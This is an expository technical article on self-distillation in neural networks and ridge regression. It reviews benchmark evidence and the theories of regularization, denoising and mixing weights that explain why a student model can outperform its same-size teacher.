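# Why a self-distilled student can be more accurate than its teacher: theories and evidence

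## What self-distillation is and what has to be explained

In self-distillation, a developer first trains a machine-learning model, the teacher, on labeled examples. The developer then trains a second model of the same architecture, the student, to reproduce the teacher's predictions, usually on the same examples. The method descends from knowledge distillation, which transfers the abilities of a large teacher to a small student that takes less computation to run. A self-distilled student is no smaller than its teacher. The method drew attention because the student often classifies new examples more accurately, typically by 0.1 to 2 percentage points on standard image benchmarks, even though the second training run adds no new data.

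### Soft labels and the loss

A hard label names a single class, such as "dog". A soft label gives a probability for every class. Neural networks produce soft labels as a matter of course: the network computes one score per class, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, controlled the softness of these labels with a temperature $T$. If $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, the probability of that class is

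$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose the logits for dog, wolf and car are 5, 2 and 0. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At $T = 4$ they are 57%, 27% and 16%. The order stays the same, but the higher temperature gives the student a much stronger signal that this dog looks more like a wolf than a car. Researchers call the information in these lower-ranked probabilities dark knowledge.

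The student's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has two parts. In the notation of Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, it is

$$\xi \cdot \ell(\text{teacher's prediction}, \text{student's prediction}) + (1-\xi) \cdot \ell(\text{original label}, \text{student's prediction})$$

Here $\ell$ measures the mismatch between a target and a prediction. For classification it is usually the cross-entropy, which grows when the student gives a low probability to a class with a high target probability. For regression it is the squared difference. The mixing weight $\xi$ sets how much the teacher's predictions count relative to the original labels. Practitioners keep it between 0 and 1, though some of the theory drops that restriction. At temperatures above 1, the gradients from the soft-label part shrink roughly as $1/T^2$, so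 Hinton and colleagues multiplied that part by $T^2$ to keep the two parts balanced.

Setting $\xi = 1$ removes the original labels, which Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, call pure distillation. Setting $\xi = 0$ removes the teacher's predictions from training, and in the simple regression models that most of the theory uses, the student is then identical to the teacher. A neural network trained with $\xi = 0$ differs slightly from its teacher because it starts from different random weights, so a careful experiment compares the student with both the teacher and a second network trained only on the labels. Each pass of self-distillation is called a round, and the student from one round becomes the teacher in the next.

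### From small students to equal ones

Hinton and colleagues, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana's group, wanted small models for deployment. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained on the labels made 146. The same small network made 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels, and it could even recognize a digit missing from its own training examples. The drop from 146 to 74 is easy to explain, because the teacher was bigger and had trained on shifted copies of the images that the student never received. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) removed the size advantage by giving student and teacher the same architecture. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, distillation without the labels reduced the error of their largest DenseNet (a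 type of image network) from 16.87% to 16.00%, and that of their smallest from 18.25% to 16.95%. Keeping the labels in the loss gave smaller gains. Language models, however, improved only when the labels were kept. On the ten-class benchmark CIFAR-10, the three largest of the eight students did slightly worse than their teachers.

### How large the effect is

A student's gain over a badly trained teacher proves little, because training the teacher better might have produced the same gain. In *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) raised this concern about three theoretical papers that also reported image experiments: Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett's *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (2020), Borup and Andersen's *Even Your Teacher Needs Guidance* (2021) and Allen-Zhu and Li's *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation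 in Deep Learning* (2020). They trained stronger teachers and compared the results. ResNet and VGG are families of image networks, and augmentation means training on altered copies of the images.

| Source | Network | Benchmark | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobahi and colleagues | ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | 80.5% | 81.3% | 0.8 |
| Mobahi and colleagues | VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 55.0% | 56.5% | 1.5 |
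| Borup and Andersen | ResNet34 | CIFAR-10 | 84% | 85% | 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | ResNet34 | CIFAR-10 | 93.65% | 94.21% | 0.56 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | ResNet34 | CIFAR-100 | 71.66% | 73.14% | 1.48 |
| Pham and colleagues | ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 95.56% | 95.84% | 0.28 |
| Pham and colleagues | ResNet18, augmentation | CIFAR-10 | 97.16% | 97.40% | 0.24 |
| Pham and colleagues | VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 94.39% | 94.50% | 0.11 |
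| Pham and colleagues | VGG16, augmentation | CIFAR-10 | 96.19% | 96.49% | 0.30 |
| Pham and colleagues | ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 76.30% | 77.73% | 1.43 |
| Pham and colleagues | ResNet18, augmentation | CIFAR-100 | 78.22% | 80.71% | 2.49 |

These figures are old, and the gaps between teacher and student matter more than the accuracies themselves. A CIFAR-10 teacher at 80.5% was weak even for 2020, when much smaller networks could pass 95%. The gain persists with a better teacher. Without augmentation, the ResNet18 student makes about 6% fewer errors than its teacher on both benchmarks, or 28 fewer out of 10,000 images on CIFAR-10. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier work because it leaves out the strongest teachers Allen-Zhu and Li reported. One of those, a wide ResNet, scored 81.51% on CIFAR-100, and its student scored 83.56%.

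The smallest gaps between teacher and student are somewhat doubtful. Over three runs, the accuracy of the ResNet18 teachers on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, about half the gain, and the VGG16 gain without augmentation was no bigger than the spread between runs. Pham and colleagues also saved the version of each model that scored best on the test set, which inflates the measured accuracy of both teacher and student.

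More recent experiments compare the student with a cleaner baseline, an identical network trained on the labels under the same settings. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) reports that the student beat a baseline accuracy of 74.42% by 2.12 points on CIFAR-100 and one of 85.43% by 1.53 points on CIFAR-10, though these modest baselines again leave room to improve. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) reports much smaller gains on images, at most 0.2 points on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 0 to 0.4 points on TinyImageNet, a 200-class photo benchmark. Self-distillation therefore improves accuracy in many settings, usually by a small amount, but in some it makes no difference.

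### Why there is a puzzle

In pure distillation, the student's targets are the teacher's predictions on the same inputs the teacher was trained on. The teacher depends only on those inputs, their labels and the random numbers that set its starting weights and the order of the examples. The student therefore learns only from a reworking of the original data, plus randomness unrelated to the task. Mobahi and colleagues called the gain in accuracy a mystery for this reason. Under the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no processing of a dataset can increase the information it holds about the process that generated it, which seems to make the gain even harder to explain.

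The inequality, however, limits only the information in the data, not how much of it a training procedure extracts. If the first run leaves some information unused, a second run on reworked labels can do better without violating the inequality. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make a more general version of this argument. They argue that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, and that computation can create usable information for an observer with limited power. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from only the rules of the game. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that extra computation can make more of a fixed amount of information accessible but can't increase that amount.

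### Ridge regression, where the arithmetic is visible

Limited computing power is not even necessary. Ridge regression, which a computer solves exactly, already shows the effect. It fits a linear rule by least squares and adds a penalty on large coefficients, choosing $\beta$ to minimize

$$\|y - X\beta\|^2 + c\,\|\beta\|^2$$

where $X$ holds the inputs, $y$ the labels, and $c$ (many papers write $\lambda$) is the strength of the penalty. Kernel ridge regression extends this to curved rules. It works from a matrix $K$ whose entries measure the similarity of each pair of training inputs; in plain ridge regression $K = XX^\top$. In both cases the fitted model's predictions on the training inputs are $K(K + cI)^{-1}y$.

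That formula becomes simple after a change of coordinates, which Mobahi and colleagues and Borup and Andersen both use. The eigenvectors of $K$ are perpendicular directions, each one a pattern that the labels might follow across the training set, and each has an eigenvalue $d$. Patterns on which similar inputs agree tend to have a large $d$; patterns that separate near-identical inputs have a small one. Along each direction the model keeps a fixed fraction of what the labels contain:

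$$s = \frac{d}{d + c}$$

This is the shrinkage factor. With $c = 1$, a direction with $d = 9$ keeps 90% of its content, one with $d = 1$ keeps half, and one with $d = 0.1$ keeps about 9%.

Whether shrinking helps depends on what it removes. Say that along one direction the labels contain a true value $a$ plus random noise with mean zero and variance $\gamma^2$. The expected squared error of the prediction is then

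$$(1-s)^2a^2 + s^2\gamma^2$$

The left term is the squared bias, the error from shrinking the truth along with the noise, and the right term is the variance, the error from the noise that remains. A smaller $s$ raises the bias and lowers the variance, and the total is lowest at $s = a^2/(a^2+\gamma^2)$.

A student trained by pure distillation with the same penalty fits labels that the teacher has already scaled by $s$. Its own fit scales them by $s$ again, for a total factor of $s^2$. With $a = 1$, $s = 0.5$ and a noise variance of 4, distillation lowers the expected error from 1.25 for the teacher to 0.81 for the student. If the noise variance is only 0.25, distillation raises the error from 0.31 to 0.58. A difference in information can't explain these changes, because anyone who knew $s$ could divide the teacher's predictions by it and recover the original labels exactly. The student improves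 on the teacher when the teacher's penalty was too weak for the amount of noise.

Without a penalty ($c = 0$), the effect disappears, because $s = 1$ and a second fit changes nothing. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, prove a broader result for generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. Their student uses only some of the teacher's input variables, and training it on the teacher's predictions leads to the same solution as training it on the labels. In linear regression, this is because projecting the labels onto the teacher's space of possible fits, and then onto the student's smaller space, gives the same result as projecting them directly onto the student's space. The student reaches that solution faster with the teacher's predictions than with the labels, because the predictions are less noisy,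 and Xie and colleagues consider this speed the real benefit of distillation. On that view, any gain in final accuracy requires something else, such as a penalty.

With only one direction, a larger $c$ would have helped the teacher in the worked example just as much as self-distillation. With many directions, a single $c$ fixes all the shrinkage factors, and squaring them gives a combination that generally no other value of $c$ reproduces. One of the main questions for the theory is how much this extra freedom helps.

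### Five explanations and three kinds of evidence

For neural networks nobody can write down the student's error so neatly, and five accounts compete.

- On the regularization account of Mobahi and colleagues, each round restricts the model to fewer and simpler patterns, which reduces overfitting.
- The denoising account, which Das and Sanghavi work out, is that the teacher's predictions contain less of the random error in the training labels than the labels themselves do.
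- Allen-Zhu and Li propose that teacher and student, having started from different random weights, pick up different features of the data, and that the student ends up with both sets.
- The dark-knowledge account goes back to Hinton and colleagues: soft labels tell the student which classes resemble each other, and hard labels do not.
- Pham and colleagues suggest that the student settles in a flatter minimum, a solution whose training loss rises little when its weights change slightly, and that such solutions do better on new data.

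These accounts overlap. In ridge regression, regularization and denoising are two descriptions of the same factor $s$. Pham and colleagues regard their flatness results as consistent with the regularization proofs.

A proof can establish that a mechanism is enough to make the student better under stated assumptions, but not that real networks satisfy those assumptions. Borup and Andersen justify their use of kernel regression by citing results that link it to very wide neural networks. Yet self-distillation generally didn't help when Allen-Zhu and Li ran it on kernel versions of image networks. The accuracy of one kernel version on CIFAR-10 fell from 76.66% to 74.46%, while the ordinary networks in the same study all improved.

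Controlled experiments change one ingredient and hold the rest fixed, so they can show whether the gain depends on that ingredient. Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced the teacher's predictions with targets that gave every class the same probability. At the best setting, training with these targets reached 95.7% on SVHN, against 95.4% for real self-distillation and 95.2% for training on labels. The gain in those runs did not come from a teacher's knowledge. This may not hold in other settings. On CIFAR-100, a similar control by Lanzillotta and colleagues gained only 0.47 points, against 2.12 for distillation.

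Measurements of trained networks, such as the flatness of a solution or how often student and teacher agree, can refute an explanation that predicts the wrong value, but they are weaker evidence for one that predicts the right value. If a student has a flatter solution than its teacher and is also more accurate, the flatness may have caused the higher accuracy, or something else that changed in the second training run may have caused both.

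## Proofs about students trained only on the teacher's predictions

The ridge example covers one direction of the data and one extra round. Mobahi and colleagues were the first to rigorously analyze many directions over many rounds. They study pure distillation on the teacher's own training inputs, with squared-error loss for both models.

### A tolerance in place of a penalty

Ridge regression fixes the penalty $c$ and accepts whatever training error results. Mobahi and colleagues do the reverse. They fix a tolerance $\epsilon$, the largest mean squared error they will accept on the $n$ training examples, and look for the simplest function that meets it:

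$$\min_f R(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 \le \epsilon$$

Here $R(f)$ is a quadratic measure of complexity that equals zero only for the function $f = 0$. In their toy example it is the integral of the squared second derivative, which is large for wiggly curves. They fix the error rather than the penalty because a developer can usually train a large network down to a chosen error but cannot know which penalty would have stopped it there.

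If the labels are so small that $f = 0$ already meets the tolerance, then $f = 0$ is the solution. Otherwise the solution uses up the whole tolerance and coincides with a kernel ridge fit for one particular $c$:

$$f(x) = k(x)^\top (K + cI)^{-1} y$$

The matrix $K$ again holds the similarities between training inputs, and the vector $k(x)$ holds the similarities between a new input $x$ and each training input. Both are divided by $n$ here. $R$ determines the similarity measure.

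The tolerance and the labels together determine $c$. Let $z_k$ be the part of the labels that lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue $d_k$. The fit keeps a fraction $d_k/(c+d_k)$ of it and misses the rest, so $c$ has to satisfy

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \left(\frac{c}{c+d_k}\right)^2 z_k^2 = \epsilon$$

This equation has no closed-form solution in general, and the proofs rely on upper and lower bounds for $c$. But the left side grows with $c$ and with the size of the labels, so smaller labels require a larger $c$. Because each round of self-distillation shrinks the labels, a student with the same tolerance as its teacher has a stronger penalty.

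### What builds up over the rounds

Write $K = V^\top D V$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues and the rows of $V$ are the eigenvectors. If $y_t$ are the labels for round $t$, with $y_0$ the original labels and round 0 the teacher's own training, then the labels for the next round are

$$y_{t+1} = V^\top D(c_t I + D)^{-1} V\, y_t$$

Multiplying by $V$ expresses the labels in eigenvector coordinates, the diagonal matrix multiplies each coordinate by its shrinkage factor, and $V^\top$ converts back. When one round follows another, the $V^\top$ at the end of the first cancels the $V$ at the start of the second. Only the diagonal matrices accumulate:

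$$B_t = \prod_{i=0}^{t} D(c_i I + D)^{-1}, \qquad f_t(x) = k(x)^\top V^\top D^{-1} B_t V y_0$$

In the formula for $f_t$, only $B_t$ changes from round to round. The model is always a weighted sum of the same basis functions, one per eigenvector, and self-distillation can only shrink the weights.

It turns some of them down much faster than others. Take two eigenvalues with $d_k > d_j$. In a single fit, the shrinkage factor for $d_k$ exceeds the one for $d_j$ by the ratio

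$$\frac{1 + c/d_j}{1 + c/d_k} > 1$$

Each further round multiplies the result by another ratio above 1. With $c$ fixed, Borup and Andersen get exactly this ratio raised to the power $t+1$. With a changing $c$, Mobahi and colleagues prove a lower bound that also grows geometrically. They call this sparsification, meaning that fewer and fewer basis functions matter. The term is a bit misleading because the suppressed weights shrink relative to the others but don't reach zero.

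Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.1 and, for simplicity, $c$ stays at 0.1. The teacher keeps 0.909 of the labels along the first direction and 0.5 along the second. After one round the student keeps 0.826 and 0.25, and after two rounds 0.751 and 0.125. A single ridge fit with $c = 0.3$ also keeps 0.25 along the second direction, but only 0.769 along the first. Self-distillation therefore preserves more of the strong direction than a larger penalty that suppresses the weak one equally.

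The difference widens with more rounds. In a single ridge fit, the ratio between the two factors cannot exceed 10, the ratio of the eigenvalues, however large $c$ becomes. With repeated self-distillation, the ratio has no upper limit. In this example it is 1.8 for the teacher, 3.3 after one round, 6.0 after two and 10.9 after three, so no ridge penalty could produce the third student's combination of factors.

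Mobahi and colleagues show that the model after any number of rounds of self-distillation equals an ordinary kernel ridge fit to the original labels, with the teacher's penalty but a kernel whose eigenvalues have changed in a particular way. In the example, one round changes an eigenvalue of 1 to 0.476 and one of 0.1 to 0.033. In this view, self-distillation amounts to changing which patterns the model treats as simple.

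### Why the solution collapses

If the tolerance $\epsilon$ stays fixed, the labels shrink every round until their mean square is at most $\epsilon$. The zero function then meets the tolerance, and because no function is simpler, the next student and every student after it predict zero for every input.

The two-eigenvalue example shows how abrupt this can be. Let the original labels have size 1 along both directions, and set $\epsilon$ to 0.129, which gives the teacher $c = 0.1$ as before. The same tolerance gives $c = 0.48$ for the first student and $c = 4.4$ for the second. The second student's predictions retain 11% of the original labels along the strong direction and 0.2% along the weak one. The mean square of these predictions is well below the tolerance, so the third student is zero everywhere.

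Mobahi and colleagues prove that collapse can't come before a certain number of rounds. Self-distillation gives a non-zero solution for at least

$$\underline{t} = \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{\|y_0\|}{\sqrt{n\epsilon}} - 1\right)$$

rounds, where $\kappa$ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. The fraction in the brackets compares the typical size of a label with the typical error that the tolerance allows. If labels are typically 100 times as large as the allowed error and $\kappa = 10$, the formula guarantees nine rounds. It is a loose bound. In the example that collapsed at the third student, it guarantees 0.18 rounds, which is to say none. Kernels on real data often have eigenvalues that span many orders of magnitude, and there the guarantee is weaker still.

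The collapse is sudden because the tolerance is fixed. Borup and Andersen show that with a fixed penalty instead, the predictions shrink towards zero but never reach it in a finite number of rounds. They also prove that any fixed positive weight on the original labels prevents the collapse. For ridge regression, Dang and colleagues prove that the expected error never rises from one round to the next if each round uses the best mixing weight. The eventual decline is therefore limited to students trained without the original labels or with a badly chosen weight on them.

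### Why a close fit at each round makes the solution sparser

Mobahi and colleagues prove that a smaller tolerance $\epsilon$ raises the level of sparsity that self-distillation is guaranteed to reach, even though a larger tolerance is a stronger form of regularization. They evaluate the lower bound on the ratio between neighboring factors at the last round that the formula guarantees, and show that it rises as $\epsilon$ falls. A model with a very small $\epsilon$ is near interpolation, meaning that it passes almost exactly through its training labels. Each round then shrinks the labels very little, but many more rounds are possible before collapse.

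Many rounds with a small penalty separate the directions better than a few rounds with a large one. Suppose we want to cut the factor for the eigenvalue 0.1 to 0.25. One round with $c = 0.3$ leaves a factor of 0.769 along the other direction, two rounds with $c = 0.1$ leave 0.826, and four rounds with $c = 0.041$ leave 0.850. This factor approaches 0.871 as the number of rounds grows and the penalty in each goes to zero. The tolerance must stay above zero, however, because a round without a penalty changes nothing.

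The guarantee is again weak. For eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, the lower bound on the ratio approaches only 1.09 as $\epsilon$ goes to zero, less than the 1.8 that the teacher with $c = 0.1$ reaches without distillation. Near-interpolation is also a poor choice for a single round, because the student barely differs from the teacher. With $c = 0.001$, the teacher keeps 0.999 and 0.990, and the student keeps 0.998 and 0.980.

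### Early stopping

Developers often limit overfitting by stopping training before the model fully fits its labels. Self-distillation also worsens the model's fit to the original labels, and it would be much less interesting if it were only an indirect form of early stopping.

Mobahi and colleagues distinguish two meanings of early stopping: running the optimizer for fewer steps, and accepting a larger training error. They treat only the second, because their analysis doesn't involve an optimizer. In their setting, accepting a larger error means a larger $c$ in a single fit, so the limit from the ridge comparison applies, and the ratio between two factors can't exceed the ratio of the eigenvalues. Early stopping in this sense does sparsify up to that limit, which self-distillation can exceed. In the example, raising $c$ from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the ratio from 1.8 to 3.1. Mobahi and colleagues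 therefore overstate the case when they say that early stopping does the opposite of sparsification.

They also tested the claim on networks. After each round of self-distillation with a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, they recorded the training loss on the original labels. They then trained networks from scratch, stopping each one when it reached one of those losses. Test accuracy should have matched if the two methods had the same effect, but it differed with both squared loss and cross-entropy.

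In *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) use early stopping in the other sense, fewer optimizer steps, and argue that it is what makes a teacher's outputs useful. A network with enough parameters can eventually fit hard labels exactly, at which point its outputs on the training set are just those labels and contain no dark knowledge. Before then, it has fitted only some patterns. For very wide networks trained with squared loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error along an eigenvector by $1 - \eta d$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $d$ the eigenvalue, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. Dong and colleagues regard these patterns as the informative ones and expect most label noise to lie in the directions learned later.

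In their experiment, a large image network was trained on CIFAR-100, and its versions after 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200 passes through the data served as teachers for a small five-layer network. The teacher showed no overfitting with longer training, yet the best student came from the 80-pass teacher. Because the student was much smaller than the teacher, this is evidence about distillation in general and only indirectly about self-distillation. It is consistent with the regression result that a student gains nothing when its teacher fits the training labels exactly.

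Early-stopped gradient descent also produces shrinkage factors. If training starts from zero and the learning rate is small, a run of length $\tau$ (the number of steps times the learning rate) fits a fraction $1 - e^{-d\tau}$ along a direction with eigenvalue $d$. For the two-eigenvalue example, the table shows how much each method keeps along the strong direction ($d = 1$) when all methods cut the weak one ($d = 0.1$) to the same level.

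| Kept along the weak direction | Self-distillation with c = 0.1 | Single ridge fit | Gradient descent, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.9% (teacher only) | 90.9% | 99.9% |
| 25% | 82.6% (1 round) | 76.9% | 94.4% |
| 12.5% | 75.1% (2 rounds) | 58.8% | 73.7% |
| 6.25% | 68.3% (3 rounds) | 40.0% | 47.6% |

Stopping gradient descent early separates the two directions better than one round of self-distillation does, unless the filtering is heavy. Mobahi and colleagues are right that the methods differ, but their argument against early stopping applies to its weaker version.

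Dong and colleagues also think that distillation can do more than early stopping. Within a single training run, their algorithm sharpens the network's current predictions towards hard labels, blends them with the given labels, and gradually shifts the weight to the predictions. On CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise, it reached 90.8% test accuracy without early stopping, while ordinary training overfitted. Sharpening amplifies the patterns that the network learned first, which plain shrinkage never does, so this result can't be attributed to the mechanism in the regression theorem.

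### The toy example and the networks

Mobahi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 11 evenly spaced points on the curve $y = \sin(2\pi x)$ between 0 and 1, to which they add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The tolerance is 0.04 (0.045 in their published code). The noise has a variance of 0.25, so the true curve would miss the labels by about six times the tolerance. A teacher that meets the tolerance therefore has to fit a lot of noise, which leaves it room to improve. The first rounds of distillation bring the fitted curve closer to the sine, later ones flatten it too much, and the solution collapses after round 3. The 11 diagonal entries of $B_t$ shrink as predicted, the small ones fastest. Borup and Andersen repeated the exercise with a different kernel and a fixed penalty of 0.2, and saw the same improvement followed by underfitting.

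In their network experiments, Mobahi and colleagues trained ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and VGG16 on CIFAR-100, with 10 chains of self-distillation for each curve. Accuracy on the original training labels fell from round to round, while test accuracy first rose and then fell. The pattern was similar with cross-entropy, which the theorem doesn't cover. Earlier studies had stopped after one or two rounds, but these chains ran for more than 10 rounds, and Mobahi and colleagues say they were the first to observe the decline in test accuracy.

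The regularization account predicts this rise and fall in test accuracy for a teacher that overfits. The pattern is not very specific evidence for that account, because any process that loses a little information each round would probably also end in decline. The weak baselines noted earlier may be due to short training, since 64,000 steps of 16 images each are only about 20 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set.

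Two experimental results fit the theorem less well. In the regression model, squared error on the original labels must rise from the first round, since every entry of $B_t$ moves further below 1. In the networks trained with squared loss, this error fell at first and rose only later. Mobahi and colleagues take this as another sign that self-distillation is not early stopping, but it also departs from their own model. In a second experiment, they replaced the teacher's soft labels with its top class. The students still improved, although only a small fraction of the labels changed because the teacher fitted its training set nearly perfectly. Choosing the top class is not a form of shrinkage, and they could only suggest a connection to learning from noisy labels.

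### From stronger regularization to lower error

The theorem describes how $B_t$ changes, but not whether the change lowers the error on new data, which depends on where the signal lies. In the earlier example, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1 and $c$ fixed at 0.1, suppose the true signal has size 1 along the strong direction and 0 along the weak one, and the noise has variance 0.1 along each. The expected error (squared bias plus variance) is then 0.116 for the teacher, 0.105 for the first student, 0.120 for the second and 0.148 for the third. If the signal lies along the weak direction instead, the error rises from 0.358 for the teacher to 0.637 for the first student. Self-distillation helps in this model when the true pattern is already simple under the kernel.

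An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Mobahi and colleagues for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, called the result fairly obvious. The reviewer argued that regularizing again helps if the teacher has too little regularization, but that it would be easier to choose a better penalty in the first place. In the example, the best single ridge fit, at $c \approx 0.18$, has an expected error of 0.108, slightly worse than the first student's 0.105. One round of distillation can therefore beat every choice of penalty for a single ridge fit. But the student's advantage here is only about 3% over a well-tuned teacher, compared with 10% over the original teacher, so tuning alone would have achieved most of the gain.

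Mobahi and colleagues sketch how their analysis could extend to new data. Standard theorems bound the gap between training and test error by a quantity that depends on the kernel's eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues of the equivalent kernel fall with every round. But training error rises in the regression model, so test error can rise even if the gap shrinks. Das and Sanghavi point out that the analysis contains no explicit label noise and no trade-off between bias and variance, both of which are needed to tell when the student is more accurate than the teacher. In their own classification experiments, pure distillation brought no gain when the labels were clean, and the gain grew as they corrupted more labels.

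The proof also depends on student and teacher having the same training inputs, which keeps the eigenvectors fixed and lets the rotations cancel. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) analyzes a version in which each round draws new inputs, labels them with the previous model and fits a new regression. It describes the outcome as a trade-off between removing noise and forgetting signal, as in the two-eigenvalue example, though the algebra is different. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, also study students trained on new inputs. On a dataset about blog posts, they found that such a student can do substantially worse than its teacher. They cite a proof that in high-dimensional ridge regression such a student can't improve on a teacher that already has too much regularization.

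The largest gap is that the theorem assumes a fixed kernel, while an ordinary network learns its features during training. Its student starts from new random weights and learns features again, so the directions that the theorem holds fixed can change from one round to the next. Like Borup and Andersen, Mobahi and colleagues rely on the link between kernels and very wide networks, and they acknowledge that real networks may not be wide enough for it to hold. The reviewer considered the link weak. Another reason for caution is that the kernel versions of image networks mostly failed to benefit from self-distillation.

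## Proofs about students that mix predictions with the original labels

In pure distillation, only the penalty determines how much the student shrinks each direction. If the original labels stay in the loss, the mixing weight $\xi$ also affects the shrinkage, and most of the proofs about how much a student can gain are about this weight.

Both parts of the loss are squared errors on the same inputs, so training the student amounts to an ordinary ridge fit to blended labels, $(1-\xi)y + \xi\hat y$, where $\hat y$ are the teacher's predictions. Along a direction with shrinkage factor $s$, the teacher's prediction is $s$ times the label, so the blended label is $1-\xi+\xi s$ times the label. The student's own fit multiplies this by $s$ once more. The student's factor is therefore

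$$s\,[1-\xi(1-s)]$$

At $\xi = 0$ this is the teacher's $s$, and at $\xi = 1$ it is the $s^2$ of pure distillation. Practitioners don't set $\xi$ above 1, but the formula works for any real $\xi$. The loss still has a single minimum because its two quadratic parts have the same curvature and their weights add up to 1.

### Bias, variance and the best weight

Das and Sanghavi measure how far the student's coefficients are from the true ones. Let $\theta_j$ be the true coefficient along direction $j$, $d_j$ the eigenvalue (the squared singular value of the data) and $\gamma^2$ the variance of the label noise. In the notation used so far, their formulas are

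$$\text{squared bias} = \sum_j \theta_j^2\,(1-s_j)^2\,(1+\xi s_j)^2$$

$$\text{variance} = \sum_j \frac{\gamma^2}{d_j}\, s_j^2\,\big(1-\xi(1-s_j)\big)^2$$

plus a constant for any directions in which the inputs never vary. As $\xi$ rises from 0 to 1, the bias grows and the variance falls. The total is quadratic in $\xi$, so calculus gives the best value directly:

$$\xi^* = \frac{\sum_j s_j(1-s_j)^2\,(\gamma^2/c-\theta_j^2)}{\sum_j s_j^2(1-s_j)^2\,(\gamma^2/d_j+\theta_j^2)}$$

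In the earlier two-eigenvalue example, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.1, the penalty is $c = 0.1$, and the noise variance is 0.1. The true coefficient is 1 along the strong direction and 0 along the weak one. The teacher's expected error is 0.341, of which 0.25 comes from noise along the weak direction. Pure distillation lowers the error to 0.161, and using the best weight, $\xi^* = 0.125/0.070 = 1.79$, lowers it to 0.118. The best single ridge fit, at $c \approx 0.36$, has a higher error of 0.171.

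These errors are larger than the ones given earlier for the same two eigenvalues because these are errors in the coefficients. The earlier figures were for errors in the predictions on the training inputs, where the weak direction matters little. An error in a coefficient counts fully, however little the training inputs vary in that direction. Das and Sanghavi note that the coefficient error equals the expected error on new inputs if the input variables are independent with variance 1. When error is measured on the training inputs instead, the best weight in this example is 0.91, and the student is hardly better than under pure distillation.

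### Weights above 1

At $\xi = 1.79$ the original labels have a weight of −0.79, so the loss falls when the student moves away from them. Das and Sanghavi call this anti-learning. It looks less strange if we write the blended label as

$$y - \xi\,(y-\hat y)$$

The term in brackets is the teacher's residual, the part of the label that the teacher did not fit. Pure distillation subtracts the residual once, and a weight above 1 subtracts more than all of it. In the example, the residual is 9% of the label along the strong direction and 50% along the weak one. Subtracting it 1.79 times removes 16% of the label along the strong direction and 89% along the weak one. After its own fit, the student keeps 76% of the label along the strong direction and 5% along the weak one. The best ridge fit keeps 74% and 22%, so it loses slightly more signal and keeps about four times as much of the weak direction.

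Anti-learning helps when the residual is mostly noise. Das and Sanghavi prove that $\xi^*$ rises with the noise variance and approaches a limit above 1 (2.10 in the example). The noise doesn't have to be extreme for $\xi^*$ to exceed 1. With the rest of the example fixed, $\xi^*$ lies between 0 and 1 only if the noise variance is between about 0.006 and 0.021. They also found weights above 1 useful in classification with many corrupted labels, although the formula covers only regression.

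### Weights below 0

If the noise variance in the example is below 0.006, the best weight is negative. The student then adds some of the residual back to the labels, which partly undoes the teacher's shrinkage. Dang and colleagues call this pro-learning and prove a simple rule for when it applies.

Let $R(c)$ be the teacher's expected squared error on new examples at penalty $c$. The mixed student's prediction is always $1-\xi$ times the teacher's plus $\xi$ times the purely distilled student's. Its error is therefore

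$$R - 2\xi\,(R-C) + \xi^2 D$$

where $C$ is the average product of the two models' errors and $D$ is the mean squared difference between their predictions. The minimum is at $\xi^* = (R-C)/D$.

The next step uses a property of ridge regression. The gap between the teacher's factor and the purely distilled student's is $s - s^2$, and differentiating $s = d/(d+c)$ shows that

$$s - s^2 = -c\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial c}$$

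Moving from the teacher towards the purely distilled student is thus the same, to first order, as raising the teacher's penalty. A student with a small $\xi$ is nearly a ridge fit with penalty $c(1+\xi)$. For larger weights, the student continues in a straight line while the ridge fits follow a curve, and this is how it reaches combinations of factors that no ridge fit has. Substituting the identity into the formula for the minimum gives

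$$\xi^* = -\frac{c\,R'(c)}{2D}, \qquad R_{\text{student}} = R(c) - \frac{c^2 R'(c)^2}{4D}$$

In the example, the slope $R'(c)$ is −2.5 and $D$ is 0.070, which gives the same $\xi^*$ of 1.79 and an improvement of 0.223.

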